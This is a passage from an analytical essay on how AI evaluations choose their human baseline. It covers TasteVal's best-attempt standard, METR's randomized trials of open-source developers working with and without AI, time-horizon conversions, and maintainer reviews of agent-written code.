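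The same choice would have changed GDPval's results. Imagine a model whose work is as good and as variable as the experts', so that it wins half of its comparisons with a single expert if there are no ties. If OpenAI had collected three expert deliverables for each task and kept the best, the model would win 25% of the time, because each of the four deliverables would be equally likely to be the best.

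A winning score is partly luck. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the experts' scores, the best of three experts would average 64.2 on a second attempt, down from 68.5, but the "best attempt" standard uses the 68.5. The models had no such advantage in TasteVal's main results, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs per model on each task but kept only the best human attempt.

### When the best attempt is a fair standard

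A best attempt is a fair standard when the buyer would also keep the best of several attempts. A company might ask three researchers to improve the same training method and use whichever version tests best. It could do the same with AI. A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while a human attempt cost $9,123, including salary. One human attempt therefore cost as much as about 32 Opus 5.5 runs, so a comparison at equal cost would also use the model's best result from those runs.

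Taking the best attempt also reduces the effect of attempts that went wrong for reasons unrelated to skill. The median TasteVal researcher worked for 67 hours, long enough to lose interest or fall ill. When only two or three people try a task, one such attempt can greatly lower the average. PaperBench's evaluators made a similar choice when they continued only the best of three human attempts on each paper. However, keeping only the best attempt also discards failures caused by the task's difficulty, which would show how hard the task is for an ordinary expert.

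Whether the best-of-three standard is cautious depends on the claim. Beating the best of three experts is strong evidence that a model outperforms a typical expert, so the standard strengthens the result for Opus 5.5. But a model that falls short of the best of three may still beat most experts. A company that wanted to argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous could make it look weaker by recruiting more people and keeping the best result.

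The number of attempts should also be the same for every task. TasteVal had at least two per task and three on average, so the standard may be higher on tasks with more attempts. Because a different specialist can produce the best attempt at each task, the baseline combines the work of up to eight people. That suits a company that can assign each problem to the right specialist, but there may be no single researcher who could perform at that level on all eight tasks.

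The choice of standard matters most for models close to the best human. Opus 4.8 had an average final score of 1.01, level with the best attempts. The average expert on each task can't score higher than the best one, so Opus 4.8's estimated score is above the typical expert's, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.92, is harder to place. It would beat two of three experts who scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 on a task, but none of three who scored 1.0, 0.97 and 0.95.

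Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between the humans, which makes the first pattern more plausible, but comparing models only with the best attempt can't show whether it holds. Also reporting how many of the 24 human attempts each model beat would show whether a model that falls short of the best attempt is still better than most of the experts.

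## The randomized trial of developers working on their own projects

The humans in METR's 2025 randomized trial were experienced developers working on projects they had known for years, so they closely resembled the maintainer in the invented bug example. METR compared their speed with and without access to AI and found that they took 19% longer when they could use it. The trial didn't compare them with an AI agent.

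### How METR ran the trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

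Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI. Of the completed issues, 136 allowed AI and 110 forbade it. Because the developers defined the issues before they knew whether they could use AI on them, they couldn't make AI look productive by dividing the same work into more issues.

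When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. When METR forbade generative AI, the developers could still use search engines and ordinary autocomplete.

The developers submitted their work to the project as usual, and another contributor typically reviewed it. The developers then reported how long they had spent on the issue, including any changes after the review. People can misremember such times, so METR also had the developers record their screens. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' reports, which is good evidence that misreported times didn't cause it.

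The recordings also showed that developers used AI on 3 of 54 issues where METR had forbidden it, and did not use it on about 16% of the issues where METR had allowed it. Both behaviors make the two conditions more alike, so they would tend to shrink any measured effect of AI.

### A slowdown that nobody expected

In the raw averages, issues took 34% longer with AI allowed. But these issues happened to be somewhat harder: the developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

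log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε covers everything else. Among issues with the same forecast, allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. The estimate of e^β was 1.19, meaning that issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

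METR had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It gave them details of the study's design and offered money for accurate predictions. The table applies everyone's figures to an issue that takes two hours without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour issue |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 min |
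| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 min |

The developers still believed AI had saved them time after weeks of using it. Their predictions of how long each issue would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they weren't poor forecasters in general. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on the issues where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected to save less time.

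Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown. One is over-optimism about AI, since developers who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Another is unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code. On the recorded issues, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the changes and doing it by hand. The other three causes are the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size, and knowledge about them that nobody had written down.

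Some developers may have valued AI for reasons other than speed. Several found that the work took less effort with it, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A task that feels easier may also feel quicker than it was.

### What METR compared

The reference human is an experienced developer who knows the project well, is paid by the hour and works without generative AI. METR compared this person with the same kind of developer using AI. Each developer worked on some issues with AI and others without it, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out.

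At the average slowdown, the maintainer who fixes the invented bug in 30 minutes would need about 36 minutes with early-2025 AI. The trial doesn't show how long an agent would take alone, whether it would succeed, or how much AI would help the contractor.

An agent that could fix the bug alone might still slow the maintainer down, because briefing the agent and reviewing its work take time. A speedup in such a trial also wouldn't show that the agent could work without the maintainer, because the maintainer chose what to delegate and repaired the results.

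Hourly pay gave the developers no financial reason to hurry. METR had considered paying bonuses for completed issues but thought this might lead people to divide their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

### Earlier trials with other people

Earlier trials had found large gains, but with different people, tasks and tools. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelancers through Upwork in 2022 and gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the user typed. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automated tests. The freelancers had six years of coding experience on average and earned between $20 and $160, depending on how quickly they finished.

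Developers with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average and those without it in 161, a 56% reduction with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%. These averages include only people who completed the task, a weakness shared by the human times METR uses to calculate its time horizon. Less experienced programmers appeared to gain more. The regression suggests that each extra year of experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, though this estimate is uncertain.

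Context played almost no part in this task. The project was a single exercise with a short description, so nobody had years of knowledge about it. The code only had to pass the tests, not satisfy a demanding reviewer. Becker and colleagues add that the training data of AI models probably included many similar web servers.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran with their own developers in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave a random group access to Copilot before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). The standard error was 10 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

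Many developers with access never tried Copilot, so Cui and colleagues scaled up the difference in output to estimate the effect on those who did. For example, if access raises the share of developers using the tool by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the estimated effect on users is 25%.

The people in these experiments were much more like METR's developers, because they worked on real company software. But the experiments measured output per week instead of the time taken for a fixed piece of work. Becker and colleagues object that AI might lead people to split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that pull request size stays fairly stable within one company. They found no sign that code quality fell at Microsoft, though a smaller share of software builds succeeded at Accenture.

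| Trial | People | Work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers | One self-contained exercise | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Company employees | Their normal work | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Experienced open-source developers | Issues in their own projects | 19% more time |

If the employees' hours stayed the same, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each. But the trials also used different AI tools, measures and tasks, so the choice of people can't account for the whole difference between their results.

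Cui and colleagues' comparisons within Microsoft come closer to isolating the effect of choosing different people. Less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it. Of the developers with below-median time at the company, 82% adopted it, compared with 72% of the rest. However, a recent hire may have less general skill, less context, or both. A senior engineer who joined last month has plenty of skill but little context, so time at the company and rank measure different mixes of skill and context.

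### Do novices still gain more than experts?

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results. In some, AI helped experts most, while in others it slowed them down or made their work worse. It also cites evidence that AI may narrow the gap between novices and experts when time is short, but help experts more when time is unlimited. If so, a trial with a one-hour cap and a trial with no cap could reach opposite conclusions about the same people.

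*LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) tested experts and novices with and without AI. AI improved the efficiency and overall quality of their work, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they benefited. But the experts didn't perform significantly better than the novices in general, so the task may not have depended much on their expertise. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) describes a study in which Zare and Assal compared novice and experienced developers and found that Copilot generally had no effect on the security of either group's code.

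Two trials in biology gave AI to novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to or above expert performance. On one coding task from ABC-Bench, novices scored 0.78 with AI and 0.17 with only the internet. The gains were more limited in a physical laboratory, though *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that AI reduced the time and number of attempts novices needed to grow cells. The researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas an expert can. Experts might therefore gain more from AI, but the trial couldn't test this because it didn't include any.

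The move from autocomplete to agents may also have changed who benefits. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Microsoft's introduction of agents that developers run from a text window. Senior engineers were more likely than mid-level ones to try Copilot's agent, and junior engineers were less likely, the reverse of the pattern with the original Copilot. One developer thought agents suited senior staff, who can break work into pieces and check the results. These figures show who tried the tool in an ordinary rollout, but they don't show who became faster.

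*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the earlier productivity literature tested first-generation tools, which complete code or answer questions. METR's 2025 trial falls partly between those tools and agents, because the developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the issues where METR allowed AI.

### Objections to the 2025 trial

METR's trial had only 16 developers, but it randomized issues instead of people, so its estimate rests on 246 issues. The interval stayed similar when Becker and colleagues accounted for similarities among issues from the same developer. It became somewhat wider when they also treated the developers as a random sample. Since the main interval starts at only 2%, a wider one might include zero.

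As a rough check, 12 of the 16 developers were slower with AI. If AI made no difference and each developer were equally likely to be faster or slower, at least 12 would be slower only about 4% of the time. So there is fairly good evidence of a slowdown among these developers, but weaker evidence about experienced developers in general, because heavy AI users may have declined to join a trial that would take AI away half the time. METR heard no such concern during recruitment, but one participant later mentioned it as a reason not to take part again.

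Critics also object that the developers had too little practice with the tools. Although 93% had used AI models before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training in a 30-minute call and later sent tips when recordings showed someone missing an easy improvement. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out the first eight issues each person worked on with AI hardly changed the result. This is good evidence against the idea that they only needed a few days to get used to Cursor.

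It is less clear whether hundreds of hours of practice would help, because only two developers in the trial were known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. METR initially knew of only one, who was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. This developer was slower with AI, and including them brought the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

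The developers may have done more work on each issue when they had AI, but the evidence is mixed. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, although a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16). Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown. Several developers also said that being in an experiment made them use AI more than was useful, and METR's data don't clearly show how much this mattered.

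Finally, much better models have since replaced the ones in the trial. METR replies that the developers mostly used leading models of the time, and that most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before models such as Claude Opus 4 came out. That answers the charge that METR tested weak AI, but the result still describes early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned from the start that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. METR's time horizon for the strongest public models has since risen from under two hours to as much as 27 hours, so the 19% slowdown is not a sensible estimate of AI's effect on such developers today.

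### The follow-up with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The group was larger and used the latest tools, including agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers came back, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, the developers chose the tasks and METR decided at random whether to allow AI.

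| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. If the old estimate and the new one for returning developers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large between them only about one time in 40. But the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't, and the tasks they submitted may also have changed.

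The new developers gained less than the returning ones, even though their projects included smaller and newer ones, where METR had thought AI might help more. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be noise.

METR considers these results an unreliable guide to AI's effect because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join or continue. When METR (2026) surveyed participants, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

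### Which way the selection biases the result

Withholding those tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and a developer submits two of every three. AI saves 6% of the time on each submitted task. If it would save 12% on the task the developer withholds, the true saving across all three is 8%. If it would save 90%, as in the example of 2 hours instead of 20, the true saving is 34%. The experiment would show 6% in both cases.

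This argument assumes that developers withhold the tasks on which AI actually saves more time. To do that, they only need to rank their tasks correctly, and in the 2025 trial they did so reasonably well, even though they expected AI to speed them up and were slower with it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up, supports the same point. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks resemble the latter, the bias is small. But they could be much more extreme, and the data can't show how extreme because nobody timed them.

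The refusals have a similar effect. People who expect the most from AI are the least willing to give it up, so the experiment is missing some of the most active AI users. METR thinks the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing users may be the ones of greatest interest.

Problems also arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Other developers ran an agent on one task while working on something else, and found it hard to tell how much time to record for each.

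METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. That seems likely, but some biases could inflate the estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of "resentful demoralization", in which people who know they are going without a useful tool put in less effort, so the tool looks better than it is. People can also work harder to prove that they can manage without AI, which has the opposite effect. Developers who describe working without AI as painful seem more likely to lose motivation than to work harder.

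### Why the unaided professional is hard to recruit

METR thinks that cutting developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50 contributed to the difficulty in the follow-up. A developer who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would lose $500 by working ten extra hours without AI at the new rate, and would gain $500 at the original rate. But METR's interviews and surveys suggest the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

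Microsoft had a similar problem with its Copilot experiment, which it ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had started asking for access. Those developers could wait for a tool they had never used, but by late 2025 METR was asking people to stop using tools that had become part of their daily work.

Recruiting enough willing people wouldn't fully restore the old comparison, because developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, a possibility Becker and colleagues raised in 2025. For example, a developer who used to fix a certain kind of bug in 60 minutes might, after a year of relying on AI, need 50 minutes with it and 75 without. A trial would show AI saving a third of the time, but compared with the developer's former speed, it saves only a sixth. The larger figure is the right one for a company wondering what would happen if it lost access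 to AI tomorrow, but the smaller one is closer to how much AI has raised the developer's output.

METR has considered several other designs. A short, intensive experiment with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't withhold the ones on which AI helps most, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then be less likely to withhold individual tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the estimate would be less precise because their skill varies so much.

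Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the recruitment problem but brings back the problem of misjudgement. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI had tripled their speed but estimated a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, possibly because they had the 2025 result in mind. Such answers would be hard to correct by a fixed amount, because METR's developers overestimated the benefit of AI in 2025, while Peng and colleagues' freelancers underestimated it, guessing a 35% gain in productivity when their completion times had more than halved.

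Comparing an older model with a newer one, as METR did in its November 2026 pilot, avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI.

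## Why the time horizon and the developer trial pointed in different directions

In March 2025 METR reported that leading AI agents could complete software tasks that take people about an hour, and in July it reported that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. METR (2025) was concerned that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general, especially so soon after the first result. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

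| | Time horizon | Developer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Skilled contractors | Experienced open-source developers |
| Context | Little or none | About five years on the project |
| Tasks | Self-contained, so that software can score them | Real issues from the developers' own projects, mostly under two hours |
| Standard for success | An automatic check | Work fit to merge, usually after another contributor's review |
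| Role of AI | An agent works alone | A person works with AI, or chooses not to |
| Quantity measured | Length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time | Change in the person's working time |
| Result in early 2025 | About an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time |

Both results can be right because they measure different things. The time horizon measures the length of the jobs an agent can finish alone, based on how long those jobs take a newcomer. The trial measured how AI changed the time that developers who already knew the project needed for their work.

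The invented bug shows how one agent can produce both results. The contractor needs six hours to fix it, so an agent with a six-hour horizon should fix such bugs half the time. The maintainer needs 30 minutes to fix the bug and another 30 to review an agent's attempt. If the maintainer reviews every attempt and fixes the bug personally when the agent fails, the average is 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 minutes, 50% longer than working alone. If the contractor does the same and takes an hour to review each attempt, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 hours, a third less than working alone.

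### Converting the developers' issues into contractor time

The trial's issues took maintainers two hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they used most, had a time horizon of about one hour, but that horizon is measured in contractors' time. In METR's small experiment on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a two-hour issue would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours.

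On METR's success curve with a slope of 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 9% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 3% chance of completing a 36-hour one. Without the conversion, either would count as a two-hour task, and the agent's chance would be 33%. So if the conversion is right, the agents of early 2025 should have failed on nearly all the developers' issues, and the two studies don't conflict.

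The conversion assumes that a ratio measured on issues that maintainers fixed in 5 to 20 minutes also holds for two-hour issues. The same data fit about as well if a newcomer needs about 80 extra minutes whatever the length of the task. In that case, a two-hour issue would take a newcomer 3 hours 20 minutes, and the agent's chance of success would be 23%. The conversion also assumes that contractor time predicts an agent's success on real issues as well as it does on METR's self-contained tasks. Finally, it treats every issue as if it had the average length, although some took only minutes.

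Even if all of this holds, the calculation predicts only how often an agent would fail when working alone. Developers in the trial could use a partial answer, ask a question about an unfamiliar tool, or ignore the AI. Frequent failure would explain why AI didn't help them much, but not why it slowed them down.

### Did AI slow developers more on work they knew well?

If context explains the slowdown, AI should have slowed the developers most on the work they knew best. Becker and colleagues could check this because developers had rated many of their issues before starting them. They rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5, and how far they could do the work without documentation or web searches from 1 to 3. The slowdown was larger on issues where they reported a lot of experience, and on issues they could do from memory.

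Becker and colleagues call this "moderate evidence". They have ratings only for the second half of the issues, and they warn that the trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably. They looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown, so some patterns would probably appear by chance. METR also did not assign familiar and unfamiliar issues at random, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how specialised the code was.

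The ratings also don't separate knowledge of the project from experience with the type of task. Someone who has written dozens of parsers would report a lot of experience with a parser issue even in a project they had never seen. All the developers knew their projects well, so the comparison is between a maintainer's more familiar and less familiar work. It can't show how AI would have affected a newcomer's work.

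The developers' comments fit the pattern. One, who had never used Git hooks before (scripts that run automatically when a developer records changes), thought the issue would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that their own project had a certain helper function. But a developer who maintained a very specialised part of the code said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Others complained that the AI put changes in the wrong place, as a new contributor might, or didn't know that a strange-looking line was there to support old data.

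These comments describe two effects of context. An agent that lacks the project's unwritten knowledge produces worse changes, and a developer who has that knowledge has less time to save. Joel Becker, who worked on both METR studies, discussed the second effect in his 2025 talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*. He pointed out that an expert may already know the solution and have little left to do except type it. If typing a fix takes 10 minutes, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 8, even a perfect agent saves only 2 minutes. Giving the agent more project knowledge would reduce the first effect but not the second.

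### Agents working alone on the trial's issues

METR also gave some of the trial's issues to an agent, which is a much more direct test of the conversion to contractor time. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published that August, covers 18 issues: 15 from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and 3 from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one alone. METR then ran tests that the agent had not seen, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

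The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. The next table shows what METR's success curve would predict for a 1.3-hour issue, again with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1.

| Assumed contractor time | Hours | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the maintainer's | 1.3 | 43% |
| 80 minutes longer | 2.6 | 28% |
| 5 times as long | 6.5 | 13% |
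| 18 times as long | 23.4 | 4% |

The result is closest to the prediction that does not adjust for context, and it also fits a fixed delay of 80 minutes. The success rates predicted from the two ratios are too low. Some of the issues were much shorter than average, and accounting for them would raise the prediction for a ratio of 5, perhaps to nearly 20%. The evidence against a ratio of 5 is therefore weaker than the evidence against 18. Still, the 10-to-36-hour figure probably exaggerates how hard the trial's issues were for an agent, at least when passing tests counts as success.

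Context may matter less for these 18 issues than for most work. Developers on both projects discuss everything in public, and METR's staff read all the issues and concluded that none required private knowledge. They also installed the necessary software in advance, saving newcomers time. They chose issues for which the maintainer had written tests, and such issues may be more clearly specified than usual.

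METR considers the 38% substantial evidence that the core of these issues was no harder for the agent than METR's own one-hour tasks. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that maintainers timed the open-source issues while contractors timed its own tasks, and suggests that this should make the open-source issues easier. That looks backwards, because an issue that takes a maintainer an hour would take a contractor longer, so it should be harder than a task that takes a contractor an hour.

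### Passing tests and producing mergeable work

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none mergeable. Each had at least three of the five kinds of problem METR looked for. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

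Fifteen changes are too few to show that the agent could never produce mergeable work. If 18% of its changes were mergeable on average, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none in 15 attempts. The comparison still shows how much the standard matters, because METR applied both standards to the same changes and the same human times. On the tests, the agent did about as well as its horizon predicted, but it did much worse on the merge standard, the one the developers in the trial had to meet.

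An agent's change can save a developer time even if it isn't mergeable. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) per issue to do the work themselves. On these figures, starting from the agent's change would save time if prompting, waiting and working out what was wrong took less than 36 minutes.

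The 42-minute figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the reviewers could compare each change with the maintainer's finished solution, whereas a developer using AI has to find the faults without one. METR also describes the estimates as very rough. Still, judging by these estimates, it seems that the stricter standard, like the lack of context, can more easily explain a small benefit from AI than a slowdown.

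### Maintainers reviewed changes that had passed the tests

The August reviewers were METR's own staff, who might have been harsher than the projects' maintainers. In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They reviewed 296 changes written by agents built on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

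The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier or otherwise accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The rejected changes were mostly close to acceptable, since the maintainers judged the average change across all 47 to be about 90% of the way to mergeable. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the last details, on which maintainers' preferences differ.

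METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models' corrected merge rates were 24 percentage points lower than their success rates on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower before the correction.

METR's counts imply that the maintainers rejected a little over 60% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They also rejected 32% of the human-written changes, so reporting only the first figure would make the AI's work look worse than it was. With the correction, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not be merged.

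The human-written changes are a demanding comparison because developers had usually revised them after feedback, while each agent had one attempt. A person's first draft might also have scored below 68%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old changes. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. METR warns against reading the study as a comparison of people and AI under equal conditions, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the agents' problems.

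About half of the changes that passed the tests were acceptable here, compared with none in the August study. The tasks were much smaller, as the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August. Some of the models were also newer. Ignoring missing tests would not have made the August changes acceptable, because each had at least two other kinds of problem.

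Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a project's developers write its tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different one that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

When METR ran its developer trial, leading models already passed the tests on 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues, which is one reason the slowdown surprised people. METR says the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown "slightly less surprising". That modest wording seems right, because even after the correction, the maintainers would have merged a good share of the models' work.

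### From little help to a slowdown

The developers could choose not to use AI, so a useless tool should have left their speed unchanged. Since they slowed down, they must have either misjudged when AI would help or cared about something besides speed. Afterwards they mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time, which is direct evidence of misjudgement. Overconfidence is therefore a likely reason that AI's frequent failures slowed them down.

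Some of that time went to writing prompts and checking the AI's output. The slowdown adds 23 minutes to a two-hour issue. Based on the shares of time measured from the screen recordings, developers would spend about 13 minutes on such an issue reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 6 minutes waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking things up, but evidently this didn't save enough time to make up for the new work.

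Checking an AI's work can save time even when the AI is usually right. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and an undetected mistake adds four hours of work later. Skipping the review saves time only if fewer than about 4% of changes contain such a mistake. Becker suggests that developers might need AI to be right 95 to 99% of the time before they could accept its work quickly, though nobody has measured that threshold. A 50% time horizon is little evidence of whether an agent is close to that level of reliability.

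Becker also describes how dividing work with an agent can slow a developer down. An agent may do the first half of an issue faster than the developer would but be unable to do the second. If the second half depends on how the first one works, the developer has to study the agent's code before continuing, and may finish sooner by doing both halves alone.

The evidence that unfamiliar tools contributed to the slowdown is weaker. Some developers normally used a different code editor and switched to Cursor for the issues where METR allowed AI, so they might have lost time to new menus and keyboard shortcuts. But developers who used similar editors in both conditions were slowed down by 24%, slightly more than the whole group.

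The agents in METR's tests may also have been better equipped than the AI in the trial. METR works hard to get good performance from a model and lets it work through a task at length. In normal use, Cursor's models generated no more than a few thousand tokens (pieces of words). This could have widened the gap between the two studies' results, although Becker and colleagues note that earlier trials found speedups with tools that also generated little text.

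Real issues can also be harder than tidy benchmark tasks of the same length. Kwa and colleagues checked METR's longer tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. The average task had about three, and none had more than eight. Each additional feature lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points below what the task's length predicted. METR hasn't published such ratings for the trial's issues. Messiness may have made some of the work harder, though the 38% pass rate suggests that it didn't make the core programming much harder.

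### How much comes from the choice of human

The developers' familiarity with their projects is clearly part of the choice of reference human, and so is any difference in general skill. METR's contractors were competent professionals, but the trial's developers ranked about third among the contributors to their projects, so they may have been faster for reasons besides familiarity. If METR had run the trial with newcomers to those projects, AI would probably have looked better. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in unfamiliar code.

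The two studies also differed in ways that don't depend on whose time serves as the reference. METR could have scored agents by merge decisions while still using contractors' times, or tested maintainers on self-contained tasks. The same is true of the agent's setup, the messiness of the tasks, and whether the study measured a person with AI or an agent alone. Overconfidence is also a separate issue, since a contractor could be just as wrong about how much AI helps.

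However, meeting the merge standard depends partly on context. A contributor has to know what a project's maintainers want to decide where a function belongs, how much to document and which old behaviour to preserve. On METR's own issues, the contractors may have spent part of their extra time learning the maintainers' standards. If so, scoring by tests would have shortened the contractors' times as well as raised the agents' success rates.

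None of METR's studies varied both context and the standard for success:

| Study | What METR compared | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own issues | Contractors' and maintainers' times | Automatic tests |
| August 2025 issues | Tests and mergeability | Contractors' times |
| SWE-bench review | Tests and mergeability, for AI and human changes | Measured human times |
| 2025 developer trial | Maintainers with and without AI | Newcomers to the projects |

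This evidence supports context as a real cause, but probably a smaller one than the 10-to-36-hour calculation suggests. The evidence for the standard for success is stronger, because METR twice applied two standards to the same AI changes and found a large gap each time. There is no reliable estimate of how much of the 19% slowdown either cause explains. Both can explain why AI's benefit was small, but explaining a loss also requires overconfidence or a preference for easier work.

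A study that separated them would give the same issues to maintainers and contractors, with and without AI, and to agents alone, then score all the work by both tests and maintainers' reviews. It would need many people, because anyone who repeated an issue would remember the first solution, and a contractor who stayed on a project would stop being a newcomer. It would also be expensive. If contractors took 10 to 36 hours on each of 50 issues that take maintainers two hours, one set of attempts without AI would cost $75,000 to $270,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers in 2025.

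## AI agents measured on company researchers' own work

AI companies can observe agents on real work without recruiting anyone, because their own researchers give agents tasks all day and the software records the work. These researchers know the projects and want usable results. But nobody does the same tasks without an agent, so the companies have to estimate how long a person would have taken.

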